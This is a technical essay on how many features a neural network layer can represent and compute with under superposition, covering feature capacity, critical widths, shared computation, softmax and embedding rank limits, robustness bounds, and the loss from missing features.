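Sharing dimensions also makes a network more vulnerable to small, deliberate changes in its input, which the ordinary loss doesn't measure. Where feature directions overlap, an attacker can disturb the reading of one feature by slightly changing many others. Elhage and colleagues calculated the most damaging small change for each network and found that vulnerability to it more than tripled as features began to share dimensions.

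### How much of a dimension a feature gets

"Shared" covers a wide range of cases, since a feature may overlap with one other or with dozens. Scherlis, Sachan and colleagues (2022), in *Polysemanticity and Capacity in Neural Networks*, therefore measure the fraction of a dimension that each feature takes up. This is its feature capacity:

Cᵢ = (Wᵢ · Wᵢ)² / Σⱼ (Wᵢ · Wⱼ)².

The numerator is the feature's overlap with itself, squared. The denominator adds up its squared overlaps with all features, including itself. If no other feature overlaps with it, the two are equal and the capacity is 1. A feature that shares a dimension with one opposite partner of the same length has a capacity of 1/(1 + 1) = 0.5. In a regular pentagon, each feature has a capacity of 1/2.5 = 0.4, and the five capacities add up to 2, the number of dimensions. Total capacity can never exceed the number of dimensions. Scherlis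 and colleagues set the capacity of an ignored feature to 0. Elhage and colleagues had used the same quantity earlier, calling it feature dimensionality.

When Elhage and colleagues trained a network with 400 equally important features and 30 dimensions, the capacities clustered at particular fractions, including 0, 2/5, 1/2, 2/3 (three features in a triangle) and 3/4 (four at the corners of a tetrahedron). Pairs of features in opposite directions were the best arrangement over a wide range of sparsities. They suspect that this geometry is partly a quirk of their model, which seems right because the capacities vary smoothly in the model of Scherlis and colleagues.

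When a network is at its lowest loss, all features that each get part of a dimension have the same marginal gain, meaning the fall in loss from a little more capacity. If feature B had a higher marginal gain than feature A, moving a little capacity from A to B would lower the total loss. Some features get a whole dimension, the most a feature can use, because their marginal gain is still above the common level at that point. Others get no capacity because their marginal gain is below the common level from the start.

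Scherlis and colleagues derive this rule by assuming that extra capacity never raises the loss and that some set of weights can produce any division of the budget. The rule does not guarantee that features will share dimensions. Spreading capacity over several features can be the better choice if each increment given to a feature lowers the loss by less than the one before. If each increment lowers the loss by more, completing one feature is always better than starting another, so every capacity is 0 or 1.

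When features share dimensions, a less useful feature can take some space from a more useful one without displacing it, unlike in the linear theorem of Huang and colleagues.

### An example with four features

To calculate the capacities exactly, Scherlis and colleagues use a network that has to predict a single number, y = Σ vᵢxᵢ². The xᵢ are independent features with mean 0 and variance 1, and vᵢ is the importance of feature i. Each of the D neurons squares a weighted sum of the features, and the output is the total of these squares plus a bias. With as many neurons as features, the network could compute y perfectly.

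In this model the relevant measure of sparsity is kurtosis. For a variable with mean 0 and variance 1, the kurtosis k is the average of its fourth power, which is large when the variable is usually near zero and occasionally far from it. A normal distribution has k = 3. If a feature is present in a fraction p of inputs, and its values when present are spread evenly around zero, then k = 1.8/p. This is 1.8 for a feature that is always present, 3 for one present in 60 per cent of inputs and 11 for one present in about 16 per cent.

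For k above 3, the best capacity for feature i is

Cᵢ = (k − 1)/(k − 3) · vᵢ/λ − 2/(k − 3),

with anything below 0 set to 0 and anything above 1 set to 1. The number λ has the same value for all features and is chosen to make the capacities add up to D.

With a kurtosis of 11, two neurons, and four features with importances 4, 1, 1 and 0.1, the formula becomes Cᵢ = 1.25vᵢ/λ − 0.25, and the capacities add up to 2 when λ = 5/3.

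| Importance | Result of the formula | Capacity | Marginal gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 2.75 | 1 | 32 |
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 5.6 |
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 5.6 |
| 0.1 | −0.175 | 0 | 0.5 |

The most important feature gets a full dimension. Its marginal gain is still 32 at that point, but a feature can use at most one dimension. The two middle features share the other dimension and have equal marginal gains, as the rule requires. For the last feature, even the first bit of capacity would lower the loss at a rate of only 0.5, so the network gives it none.

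If the network used its second neuron for one of the middle features and left out the other, its loss would be 10.1. Sharing the neuron between them reduces the loss to 3.4. Most of the remaining loss comes from the shared neuron, which squares a sum of the two features and so produces a term in their product that the target doesn't contain. Scherlis and colleagues call such terms hallucinated correlations. To keep this term small, the network computes each of the two features at 83 per cent of its proper strength.

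A short calculation shows why a kurtosis of 3 is the threshold for sharing neurons. Suppose there are two features of importance 1 and a single neuron. Ignoring one feature gives a loss of k − 1, where k is the kurtosis, while sharing the neuron gives a loss of 4(k − 1)/(k + 1). The two losses are equal when k is 3, and sharing gives the lower loss only when k is greater than 3. At a kurtosis of 3 or below, the best network therefore gains nothing from sharing and uses its D neurons for the D most important features, as a linear network would.

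Above a kurtosis of 3, the sparser the features are, the less important a feature has to be for the network to ignore it entirely. With six features in three dimensions, five of them of importance 1, the network ignores the sixth at a kurtosis of 11 if its importance is below 0.29. At a kurtosis of 101, the threshold is 0.03. The importance at which the sixth feature gets its own dimension changes proportionally much less, from 1.9 to 2.4. Greater sparsity therefore mostly benefits the least important features, which get a small share of capacity instead of none.

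### From partial to full representation

A layer in a real classifier may have to represent thousands of features in hundreds of dimensions. In *Emergent Phases of Superposition*, Guo, Liu and Gore (2026) trained Elhage and colleagues' toy model at that scale, with n = 10,000 equally important features. Each feature was present in 0.5 per cent of inputs, so an input contained E = 50 features on average. When present, a feature had a strength between 0 and 2, with an average of 1. They trained the model for 30,000 steps, using new inputs at every step.

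In narrow layers, the features split into two groups, one with directions of nearly equal length and the other with directions of almost zero length. Guo and colleagues call this partial representation. As they widened the layer, the first group grew until it contained all 10,000 features, which is full representation. The layer represented more features than it had dimensions at every width, so throughout the partial phase it made some features share dimensions and dropped others.

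All the features in this experiment had the same frequency and importance, so the random starting weights and the order of the data must have determined which ones were represented. But when Guo and colleagues repeated several settings with ten different random seeds, the fraction of features represented hardly varied. So the width determines how many interchangeable features are represented, but which ones is a matter of chance, much as in the lottery of Jiang and colleagues.

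Guo and colleagues explain the transition by comparing the error from dropping a feature with the error from representing it. Dropping a feature adds an error of about 0.0067 here, whatever the width. Representing it adds interference, which falls as the layer gets wider. If all 10,000 features had directions of length 1, the interference in a single reading would typically be about 0.8 at width 100, 0.43 at width 350 and 0.25 at width 1,000, before the bias and the ReLU filter out part of it. A feature that is present has an average strength of 1, so at width 100 the interference would obscure most of the signal. The network therefore has a lower error if it drops many features and keeps the rest readable.

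This comparison gives the critical width, at which the network comes to represent every feature. In the limit of very many features, with only a small fraction present at once, it is of the order of E log(n/E), or about 265 for n = 10,000 features with E = 50 active. The trained networks represented every feature at widths of 350 and above, with up to 29 features per dimension. The critical width is twice the width at which representing a feature and dropping it add the same loss, because each additional feature also interferes with the readings of all the others.

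Well below the critical width, the loss comes mostly from dropped features. It is then proportional to E and falls only slowly as the layer gets wider. Well above the critical width, the loss comes from interference, so doubling the width halves it, and doubling the number of active features nearly quadruples it. Just above the critical width, every feature has a direction, but the readings are still noisy.

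The expression E log(n/E) also appears in compressed sensing, which studies how to recover a long list of numbers from a few weighted sums of them. If at most k of the n numbers are nonzero, recovery takes on the order of k log(n/k) sums. Elhage and colleagues treat this as an upper bound on how many features a layer can pack in, because compressed sensing allows any amount of computation for the recovery, while their network has only one linear step and a ReLU. The results of Guo and colleagues suggest that this simple network comes within a constant factor of the bound.

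By this bound, a layer must be twice as wide to hold twice as many features, if the frequency of each feature stays fixed. When each feature is present in 0.5 per cent of inputs, as in this experiment, the critical width is about 2.65 per cent of the number of features. The width has to grow this quickly because adding features also increases how many are present at once. This limits how many features a layer of moderate width can hold, even though the number of directions almost at right angles to each other grows exponentially with the number of dimensions.

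The required width grows slowly if the additional features are so rare that the number present in an input stays the same. With 50 active features, the formula gives a width of about 265 for 10,000 features in total and about 495 for a million, so a hundred times as many features need less than twice the width. A domain can therefore contain far more relevant features than a layer has dimensions without causing a shortage, as long as few of them are relevant to any one input. This considerably weakens the argument's first premise, at least for storage, because we can't tell from the number of features in a domain whether a network is short of room for them.

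Features of real data differ in frequency, so Guo and colleagues also trained networks in which a feature's frequency fell as a power of its rank. The layer represented the most frequent features first and the rarest last. When the frequencies were more unequal, the layer had to be wider to represent the rarest features. The loss was still lower, because frequent features took up more of the space and so had less interference.

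This clear division into represented and ignored features holds only up to an exponent of about 1. At an exponent of 2, the groups had merged, and the lengths of the directions decreased smoothly from the most frequent feature to the rarest. The toy experiment of Michaud and colleagues used an exponent of 1.4, which is between these two values. If real features have similar frequencies, it may be impossible to say exactly which ones a layer has captured.

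### When the most frequent features drop out

One experiment with the same toy model seems to contradict this. In the LessWrong post *Effects of Non-Uniform Sparsity on Superposition in Toy Models*, Jain (2024) trained networks with five features and two dimensions and gave each feature a different sparsity. When all five were equally important, the networks did not represent the least sparse features, those that occur most often. Jain, who ran each setting with eight random seeds, found the result surprising and could not explain it.

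One reader argued that frequent features take up the most space because each needs more of a dimension to itself, and that several sparser features can fit in the same space. Another guessed that a feature present in nearly every input ends up in the bias, so the network always predicts it.

The formulas for two features in one dimension suggest that both are partly right. The loss from dropping a feature, p/3 − p²/4, rises with the feature's frequency p until p = 2/3 and then falls, because the bias can supply the average of a feature that is almost always present. Dropping a feature that is present in every input adds as much loss as dropping one that is present in a third of them. However, the interference that a feature causes keeps growing with its frequency, because it clashes with other features more often.

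Suppose a network has one dimension for three equally important features, and any two of them can share it by pointing in opposite directions. Two of the features are each present in 30 per cent of inputs. If the third is present in 50 per cent, the loss is lowest when the network keeps it and drops one of the others (0.128, against 0.134 for dropping the third). If the third is present in 90 per cent, the loss is lowest when the network drops it (0.128). Dropping one of the others instead gives 0.168, and keeping only the third gives 0.155.

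In Guo and colleagues' runs with an exponent of 0.2, even the most frequent feature was present in only about 0.5 per cent of inputs. At such frequencies the bias doesn't help and any two features very rarely clash, so it is nearly always better to keep the more frequent of two features. Elhage and colleagues found the same in a network as small as Jain's. They started with five features arranged in a pentagon, each present in 5 per cent of inputs, and varied how often one of them appeared. When they made it more frequent, the other features moved away from it. When they made it rare enough, it vanished, and the remaining four formed two opposite pairs.

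The two results are therefore probably compatible: increasing a feature's frequency makes the network more likely to capture it when the frequency is low, and less likely when it is very high. This is an inference from the formulas, and nobody has tested it directly. It would be wrong if the features that Jain's networks dropped were present in, say, only a fifth of the inputs, and the text of the post doesn't give their frequencies. Alternatively, training may have got stuck, since Elhage and colleagues report that networks with two hidden dimensions are unusually hard to train.

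### What these models leave out

Like the linear theorem, most of these results leave out correlated features. Elhage and colleagues trained networks on sets of features that are always present or absent together. The networks tended to store the members of a set at right angles. When there wasn't enough room, they placed the members close together, and with even less room, they merged them into a single direction representing their sum. With three such pairs in two dimensions, the six features formed a hexagon when they were sparse, with the members of each pair side by side, and collapsed into three merged directions as they became more frequent. Features that never occur together tended to share a dimension, pointing in opposite directions.

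In a classifier, an animal feature and a vehicle feature can share space with little interference, while the features of similar animals compete with each other. A classifier short of room would then lose fine distinctions first, such as between a dog and a cat with similar fur and ears. Guo and colleagues considered only a simple form of correlation, in which the number of features present varies more from input to input than it would by chance, and found that it raised the critical width.

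Unlike a classifier, the toy networks of Elhage and of Guo also have to reproduce the strength of every feature. This probably exaggerates how much width a classifier needs, since a classifier's features often duplicate one another. On the other hand, the toy networks receive their features as separate numbers, whereas a classifier has to compute them from pixels.

Elhage and colleagues tested a simple computation by training networks to output the absolute value of each of 100 features using 40 neurons. Without sharing, each feature needs two neurons, one for positive values and one for negative, so 40 neurons could handle only 20 features. When the features were sparse enough, the trained networks computed approximate absolute values for more features than they had neurons. The limits on computing with shared neurons are separate from the limits on storing features.

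The results for very small networks describe the best solution found in many attempts. For one series of experiments with five neurons, Elhage and colleagues trained 1,000 networks for each setting and showed the one with the lowest loss. A classifier trained only once may end up with a higher loss. In the much larger networks of Guo and colleagues, separate runs reached almost the same loss, which suggests that bad luck in training matters less as the number of features and dimensions grows.

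## Limits on what a narrow network can compute

A classifier that stores features for fur and whiskers in one layer still has to compute with them in the next, for example to detect whether a photograph shows both. Computing with features takes more capacity than storing them, and some limits on this computation hold regardless of how much data the network sees or how long it trains. Similar limits apply to the last layer, which turns features into class scores, and to networks that fit noisy data with a smooth function.

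### Combining stored features

AND is the simplest computation that needs two features at once. Its output is on only when both inputs are on. If x₁ and x₂ are each 0 or 1, a single neuron can compute it as ReLU(x₁ + x₂ − 1). A narrow network with more ANDs to compute than neurons has to share neurons among the ANDs.

Hänni, Mendel and colleagues (2024), in *Mathematical Models of Computation in Superposition*, show that storing two features does not guarantee that the next layer can combine them. A threshold along one direction may separate photographs with fur from those without, and a threshold along another may do the same for whiskers. But if some photographs lie extremely close to these thresholds, there may be no next layer whose output lets a threshold separate the photographs with both features from the rest. Hänni and colleagues therefore require that the reading of a stored feature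 always be within a small error ε of its true value.

Under that condition, they can compute the ANDs of all pairs of m features with shared neurons.

1. Connect each neuron to a random subset of the features and give it a bias of −1, so that it is active only when at least two features in its subset are present.
2. To read off "fur and whiskers", average the neurons connected to both.
3. If both are present, all of these neurons are active. If only fur is present, a neuron is active only when some other feature in its subset is present too, which is rare when inputs contain few features.

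For a fixed number of present features, the required width grows only as a power of log m if each feature has its own input, and roughly as √m if the inputs already share dimensions. Both results are for very large m. Shi and colleagues point out that the power of log m is the eighth, and that (log m)⁸ is about 25 billion for a million features. One neuron per pair would take 500 billion, so the guaranteed saving at that size is modest, and it is smaller still when ε is small.

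*The Ball and the Box* (Li, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) gives more usable numbers for a related case. A layer stores m features along random directions, k of them are present, and a separate neuron reads the AND of each pair. With the best choice of bias, all readings are likely to be correct once the layer's width exceeds about k(3λ₁ + λ₀)², where λ₁ and λ₀ are the values that a standard normal variable exceeds with probability 1/k and 1/(m − k) respectively. For 10,000 features with 50 present, λ₁ is 2.05 and λ₀ is 3.72, which gives a width of about 4,900. The same reasoning applied to single features gives k(λ₁ + λ₀)², or about 1,700, so in this setting reading every pair correctly takes nearly three times the width needed to read every feature correctly.

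Both numbers are far above the 350 dimensions that Guo and colleagues' toy networks used to represent 10,000 features. Those networks only had to keep the average error low, whereas Li and colleagues allow no wrong readings among 50 million pairs. A classifier can probably tolerate some wrong readings, so the number of dimensions it needs may well be closer to 350.

### How many combinations fit

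Adler and Shavit (2024), in *On the Complexity of Neural Computation in Superposition*, prove a limit on this sharing. They consider a network that must be able to compute any list of m′ ANDs, in any order, when its weights are set appropriately. A list of m′ different ANDs has m′! possible orders. Each order is a different function and needs different weights, so the weights must carry at least log₂(m′!) bits. For a million ANDs, that is 18.5 million bits. The network still needs 14.5 million bits if it may fail on 10 per cent of a test set with one input for each AND.

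A square matrix connecting n neurons to n others has n² weights, so at 8 bits per weight, n must be at least 1,520 for the matrix to hold 18.5 million bits. More generally, the number of neurons needed to compute m′ ANDs grows at least as fast as √(m′ log m′), so n neurons can compute at most on the order of n²/log n ANDs. By contrast, the number of sparse features they can store may grow exponentially with n.

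Adler and Shavit also construct a network that comes close to this limit. It assigns each AND a random set of neurons and sends both of its inputs there. This works for features that contribute to few outputs. A feature like fur, which probably contributes to very many, would disturb too many of these sets, so the network gives such features random sets of their own, much as Hänni and colleagues do. The results are exact, so errors don't build up when one such network feeds into another. However, the basic version allows only two features to be present at once. Allowing v features multiplies the required network size by about v·2ᵛ, which is 10,240 for ten features, and by a further logarithmic factor.

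Shi and colleagues explain that the limit applies to a network that can be set to compute any list of ANDs, while "all pairs" is one fixed task that takes almost no information to specify. The construction of Hänni and colleagues can therefore compute about m²/2 ANDs with only about √m neurons without breaking the limit. A trained classifier also has just one task, so it may need far fewer weights than the limit suggests if the combinations it needs follow a simple rule. This seems unlikely for photographs, because no formula predicts that slit pupils are worth combining with whiskers but not with hubcaps. Without such a rule, the classifier has to store the list of combinations in its weights.

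The number of weights is therefore a better guide than width to how much a network can compute. Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, similarly concluded that the number of small networks that can be packed into a large one depends on their total number of parameters, not neurons.

Image classifiers are far from the limit. ResNet-18 has about 11 million weights, which at 8 bits each could specify a little over 4 million arbitrary ANDs. Nobody knows how many combinations it takes to sort small photographs into ten categories, but millions is hard to believe. A language model with 10 billion weights could specify about 2.7 billion ANDs. Adler and Shavit mention that researchers extracted around twelve million features from Claude 3 Sonnet, a language model made by Anthropic, and thought they had probably missed the great majority. Language models could conceivably come near the limit,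 but existing feature counts are much too uncertain to tell. A network may also run out of capacity well before it reaches the limit, since the proof shows only that no network can exceed it.

### Whether training finds shared computation

The constructions prove that suitable weights exist, but training might not find them. In 2025, researchers disagreed about whether training had found such weights in one apparently clear example. In *Interpretability in Parameter Space*, Braun, Bushnaq and colleagues (2025) trained a network with 50 ReLU neurons to compute the ReLU of each of 100 inputs, most of them zero at any one time. They called this compressed computation. One neuron can compute one ReLU exactly, so the obvious solution is to compute 50 of the functions and ignore the rest. That gives an average squared error of 0.0833 per function, counting only the inputs that are not zero. The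 trained network had a lower error and treated all 100 inputs much alike.

In *Compressed Computation is (probably) not Computation in Superposition*, Bhagat, Molas-Medina and colleagues (2026) traced the advantage to a side effect of the network's design. The network embedded its inputs along random directions that were not quite at right angles, then added the embedded inputs to its output, so a little of each input leaked into the results for the others. Bhagat and colleagues showed that this is equivalent to training a plain layer on the target ReLU(x) + Mx, where the matrix M describes the leakage. When they set M to zero, the network no longer beat 0.0833. A network they had trained with leakage lost its advantage as soon as they continued training it without leakage.

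This is strong evidence against the original example, although Bhagat and colleagues could not fully explain how the network exploited M. One reader of the 2025 post replied that squared error was part of the problem, because shared neurons compute many things at low precision and squared error rewards that poorly. The reader suggested a loss that punishes large errors more heavily.

Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim (2026), in *Compressed Computation under $L^4$ Loss is likely Computation in Superposition*, tried this by replacing the square of the error with its fourth power. An error of 0.5 on one function adds as much to a squared-error loss as errors of 0.1 on each of 25 functions. With the fourth power, the single large error adds 25 times as much as the 25 small ones combined, so training favors spreading the error over many functions. Without any leakage, the network trained on squared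 error computed half of the 100 functions and ignored the rest. The one trained on the fourth power computed all 100 about equally well.

The trained network gave each input a code of 5 to 7 neurons, and each neuron belonged to the codes of 10 to 12 inputs. When Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim moved the activations of one input onto the neurons of another, the largest output was always the second input's. They also built networks from hand-designed codes and only three adjustable numbers, and the best of these had a loss 12 per cent higher than the trained network's. Computing half of the functions and ignoring the rest gave 28 times its loss. These results are good evidence that a network can learn to compute more functions than it has neurons, at least when only about two inputs are active at once.

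A network with the same 50 neurons can therefore either drop half of the functions or compute all of them roughly, depending on how the loss weighs large errors against small ones. Squared error does not always lead to dropping, since the networks that Elhage and colleagues trained to compute absolute values shared neurons between functions. This may be because their outputs passed through a final ReLU, which removes negative interference, while the outputs of Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim's networks did not. None of these experiments used cross-entropy, so it is an open question whether a classifier would drop some functions or compute all of them roughly.

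### Scores from a narrow last layer

The last layer of a classifier computes a score for each class, which is a weighted sum of the d activations it receives. The softmax function then turns the scores into probabilities. The scores for N photographs and C classes form an N × C matrix, which is the product of an N × d matrix of activations and a d × C matrix of weights. Each column of scores is therefore a weighted sum of the same d columns of activations, so the rank of the score matrix is at most d.

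A language model chooses the next word from a vocabulary of many thousands, so its true log-probabilities form a table with a row for each context and a column for each word. Yang, Dai and colleagues (2018) showed in *Breaking the Softmax Bottleneck* that if this table has a rank above d + 1, where d is the width of the final hidden layer, no setting of the weights reproduces it, however good the earlier layers are. (The extra 1 arises because adding the same number to all scores in a row does not change the probabilities.) They argued that the table for natural language very likely has a much higher rank than the widths in use at the time.

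A network with very few dimensions may be unable to give some classes the highest score. Suppose it has one dimension, no bias, and three classes with weights −1, 0 and 1. For an activation h, the scores are −h, 0 and h. The third class scores highest if h is positive, and the first if h is negative. At h = 0 all three tie, so the middle class never scores highest on its own, and its probability never exceeds one third. Changing the weights doesn't help, because one of any three different numbers lies between the other two. Adding a bias of 0.5 to the middle score lets that class score highest whenever h is between −0.5 and 0.5.

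In more dimensions, and without a bias, a class can win only if its weight vector is a corner of the shape that all the weight vectors span. Two dimensions are enough to make every weight vector a corner, since the vectors can be spaced around a circle. But with 50,000 classes on a circle, the winning score exceeds its neighbours by less than one part in 100 million, which 32-bit arithmetic cannot reliably resolve. More dimensions allow wider gaps.

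Unreachable classes are rare in practice. In *Low-Rank Softmax Can Have Unargmaxable Classes in Theory but Rarely in Practice*, Grivas, Bogoychev and Lopez (2022) searched 150 published language and translation models for words that could never get the highest score, and found some in 13 of them. These words were very infrequent, and their absence was unlikely to affect output quality.

The rank limit doesn't matter for most image classifiers either. ResNet-18 has 512 dimensions before its last layer, far more than it needs for ten classes. The limit does apply to language models. Meta's 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 (2024) has 4,096 dimensions for a vocabulary of about 128,000. But a low-rank table can closely approximate a high-rank one, so the loss in accuracy may be small. In *Why do small language models underperform?*, Godey, de la Clergerie and Sagot (2024) found clear harm mainly in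 models with fewer than about 1,000 dimensions, whose representations tended to degenerate late in training.

### Embeddings for retrieval

Many search systems have the same structure as a classifier's last layer, with documents in place of classes. They turn each document and each query into a list of d numbers, called an embedding, and return the documents whose embeddings score highest with the query's. But a query often has several right answers, so the system must be able to rank all of them above the other documents, not just put any single document first.

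Weller, Boratko and colleagues (2025), in *On the Theoretical Limitations of Embedding-Based Retrieval*, asked how many dimensions embeddings need for every possible pair of documents to be the top two results for some query. They adjusted the embeddings directly, without a language model, so that only the dimension and the optimisation could limit the result. Extrapolating from small cases, they estimated that 512 dimensions are enough for about 500,000 documents, 1,024 for about 4 million and 4,096 for about 250 million.

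They also tested existing embedding models on 50,000 short texts stating what various people like, with queries such as "who likes apples". The models' first hundred results included less than a fifth of the right texts. Weller and colleagues estimate that 1,024 dimensions are ample for every pair among 50,000 documents, so better embeddings were possible, and dimension alone does not explain the failure.

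In exact arithmetic, four dimensions are enough for a query to retrieve any pair of documents. Suppose each document has its own angle t and the embedding (cos t, sin t, cos 2t, sin 2t). The expression (1 − cos(t − a))(1 − cos(t − b)) is zero for the documents at angles a and b and positive for all others. It equals a constant plus a weighted sum of the four numbers, so a query with the negatives of those weights ranks those two documents first. The estimates of Weller and colleagues therefore reflect finite precision and imperfect optimisation as well as dimension. They matter most for collections of hundreds of millions of documents, and even there only if users ask for very unusual combinations.

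### Fitting noisy data smoothly

A network with roughly n weights can usually fit every label in a set of n training examples, including the wrong ones. In *A Universal Law of Robustness via Isoperimetry*, Bubeck and Sellke (2021) proved that fitting noisy labels with a smooth function takes on the order of n·d weights, where d is the number of input values per example. If the inputs are scaled to a typical length of 1, a function with p weights that fits such labels must somewhere have a slope of at least about √(nd/p), ignoring logarithmic factors.

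The proof compares the number of available functions with the chance that any one of them fits.

1. Take a single function whose slope never exceeds L. In high dimensions its values stay close to their average, typically within about L/√d.
2. To fit the noise in n labels, the function has to depart from its average in the right direction at most of the n points. The probability of this is on the order of e^(−nd/L²).
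3. A network with p weights can express roughly eᵖ functions that differ noticeably. One of them is likely to fit only if p is at least about nd/L², and solving for L gives the law.

Suppose a training set of n small colour photographs, each made of d = 3,072 numbers, contains a dog labelled "car". A network with n·d weights can fit that label by raising its score for "car" gradually around the photograph. If a network with only n weights fits the labels, its slope has to reach about 55 somewhere, so the score may jump from one extreme to the other within a small fraction of the usual distance between photographs. The function then looks fairly flat, with narrow spikes at the mislabelled examples. These steep places are one possible source of adversarial examples. A smaller network can stay smooth by not fitting the wrong labels.

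The theorem rests on several assumptions:

- The labels contain noise that the inputs do not explain, and the network's squared error on the training data is below the level of that noise.
- The inputs come from a distribution on which smooth functions rarely stray far from their average (a property called isoperimetry), or from a mixture of not too many such distributions. Gaussian distributions qualify.
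- The weights are of limited size, and a small change in them changes the function only slightly.

Taken at face value, the law applies to many image classifiers in use. CIFAR-10 has 50,000 training photographs, so n·d is about 154 million, 14 times the number of weights in ResNet-18. ImageNet has 1.28 million larger photographs, so n·d is about 193 billion at the usual resolution. That is about 7,500 times the number of weights in ResNet-50, a common network for this dataset, and implies a slope of about 87. These figures are probably much too high. Real photographs vary in far fewer independent ways than they have pixels, and Bubeck and Sellke suggest using a smaller effective dimension. Both datasets also have relatively few wrong labels. Large language models mostly fall outside the theorem, because they are typically trained on most of their text only a few times and do not fit its noise.

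We also learn little from the law about how many features a network can capture. A narrow network that detects fur and whiskers but does not fit the mislabelled dog's label does not meet the first assumption, so it can be as smooth as its features allow.

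## What function results from a partial set of features

The last step of the argument is that the network's output for any input is the best guess at the label that the captured features allow. This follows from the definition of the loss if the network has reached the lowest possible loss and the layers after the captured features are flexible enough. The best guess can still be systematically wrong, and a network that packs features into shared dimensions makes further errors.

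### The best guess from the captured features

Let X be the input, Y its label and Z the strengths of the captured features. The later layers receive only Z, so any two inputs with the same Z get the same output. The best output follows in four steps.

1. Take all the inputs that share one value z. Label y has some frequency P(y | z) among them, and the network has to give all of them the same probabilities q(y).
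2. Their average log loss is −Σ P(y | z) log q(y). This is smallest when q(y) = P(y | z), so the best output is the actual frequency of each label among the inputs with those features.
3. Averaged over all values of Z, the remaining loss is the conditional entropy H(Y | Z). The best predictor with access to the whole input would have a loss of H(Y | X).
4. Z is computed from X, so the difference H(Y | Z) − H(Y | X) equals the conditional mutual information I(Y; X | Z). This is the information about the label that the input contains and the captured features lack.

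In the cat's eye example, 60 per cent of the photographs with fur and no visible snout show cats, so the best output for all of them is a 60 per cent probability of a cat. The remaining loss in this group is 0.97 bits per photograph, compared with 1 bit for an even guess between two classes. If the pupil is enough to classify every one of these photographs correctly, all 0.97 bits are excess loss.

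Further training cannot bring the loss below H(Y | Z) unless it changes Z. Suwandi (2026), in *Approximate Universal Prediction under Interaction*, notes that a finite context or memory likewise sets a lower limit on a predictor's excess log loss. *From Source Reconstruction to Predictive State Preservation* (2026) proves the corresponding identity for communication, where the average loss from compressing a message equals the information about the prediction target that the receiver no longer gets.

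The identity holds only for log loss. According to *Justification of Logarithmic Loss via the Benefit of Side Information* (2014), log loss is the only loss, up to a constant factor, for which the benefit of extra information meets a natural consistency requirement. With squared error, the best output is the average of Y among the inputs with the same Z.

The proof also assumes that the later layers can set the label probabilities separately for each value of Z. Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020) drop this assumption in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*. They define the V-entropy H_V(Y | Z) as the lowest expected log loss that any predictor in an available set V can approach. If V contains every possible predictor, this is the ordinary conditional entropy, and restricting V can raise it but not lower it. The total excess loss is then I(Y; X | Z), which comes from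 the missing features, plus H_V(Y | Z) − H(Y | Z), which comes from the limits of the later layers.

The second part can be large. *Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information* (2026) points out that a layer may contain much information about the label in a form so nonlinear that a limited predictor can use little of it. In a simple case from Shi and colleagues, one dimension holds two very sparse features. A decoder with a ReLU recovers almost all of the variance of both, while a linear decoder leaves at least half of that variance unexplained.

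### Exceptions that look like noise

Suppose a network has to decide whether film reviews are favourable. Half of the reviews use positive wording (A = 1) and half use negative wording (A = 0). In 5 per cent of each half, the writer is ironic (B = 1) and means the opposite. The label is A xor B, which is 1 (favourable) when exactly one of A and B is 1.

If the network captures only the wording, the best it can do is assign a probability of 95 per cent to the label the wording suggests. It then classifies every sincere review correctly and every ironic one incorrectly.

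| Reviews | Share | Probability given to the true label | Loss per review | Contribution to the average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sincere | 95% | 0.95 | 0.074 bits | 0.070 bits |
| Ironic | 5% | 0.05 | 4.322 bits | 0.216 bits |

The average loss is 0.286 bits per review. A network that also captured irony could reduce it to zero, so all of this loss is due to the missing feature. A quarter of it comes from the sincere reviews, because a network that cannot detect irony gives their correct labels a probability below 1. The definition of utility used so far counts only the inputs in which a feature appears, so it understates how useful the irony feature is.

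From the wording alone, the ironic reviews look like labelling mistakes. The network would have the same loss and accuracy if no reviews were ironic and annotators had reversed 5 per cent of the labels at random. Its confidence would match its accuracy in both cases, but that confidence is 95 per cent for every review, so it doesn't show where the errors are. A larger network could reveal the difference, because its loss on new reviews would fall only if the exceptions followed a pattern.

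The best guess also depends on how common irony was in the training data. On a forum where 40 per cent of the reviews are ironic, the network would still output 95 per cent, but its accuracy would fall to 60 per cent and its loss would rise to 1.77 bits. If more than 22 per cent of the reviews are ironic, the network's loss exceeds that of an even guess.

Irony is useful only in combination with wording. A network that captured irony alone would have a loss of 1 bit, the same as a network with no features. Duplicate features, such as the headlights and wheels of a car, interact in the opposite way, since capturing one makes the other less useful. In both cases, a feature's utility depends on which other features the network captures, so features can't be given a fixed ranking by utility.

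Even if the network in the example captures both wording and irony, it may be unable to use irony when the later layers are too simple. Suppose only a single linear layer follows, which adds a weighted sum of A and B to a constant and turns the result into a probability. Positive and negative wording are equally common, and irony reverses the label in both cases, so the best weight for irony is zero. The loss is still 0.286 bits, the same as without irony. Adding one neuron that computes ReLU(A + B − 1) lets the network compute the correct label, because A + B − 2·ReLU(A + B − 1) equals A xor B.

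### A captured feature as a stand-in for a missing one

Irony was independent of wording, so the network could only average over it. If a missing feature is correlated with a captured one, the best predictor gives the captured feature extra weight because it serves as a proxy for the missing one.

Suppose a network must predict how far a film's rating is above or below the average. This difference is y = x₁ + x₂, where x₁ is praise for the acting and x₂ is praise for the plot. Both have mean 0 and variance 1. Films praised for one tend to be praised for the other, with a correlation of 0.6. The network detects only x₁.

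The best linear prediction multiplies x₁ by Cov(y, x₁)/Var(x₁) = 1 + 0.6 = 1.6. The 1 comes from the acting itself, and the 0.6 comes from the good plot that usually accompanies it. The mean squared error is 1 − 0.6² = 0.64, compared with 1 if the network used the true coefficient of 1.

Statisticians call the extra 0.6 omitted-variable bias. In general, it equals the coefficient of the missing variable multiplied by the slope of the line that best predicts the missing variable from the captured one. More data would make the estimate of 1.6 more precise but would not remove the bias. It is a bias because 1.6 overstates how much the acting itself contributes to the rating, but it improves predictions as long as the correlation between the two variables stays the same.

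The correlation might differ for other films. If studios tend to spend money either on famous actors or on good writers, reviews that praise the acting could be more likely to criticize the plot.

| Correlation between x₁ and x₂ | Error with coefficient 1.6 | Error with coefficient 1 | Error from always predicting the average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 (training) | 0.64 | 1 | 3.2 |
| 0 | 1.36 | 1 | 2 |
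| −0.6 | 2.08 | 1 | 0.8 |

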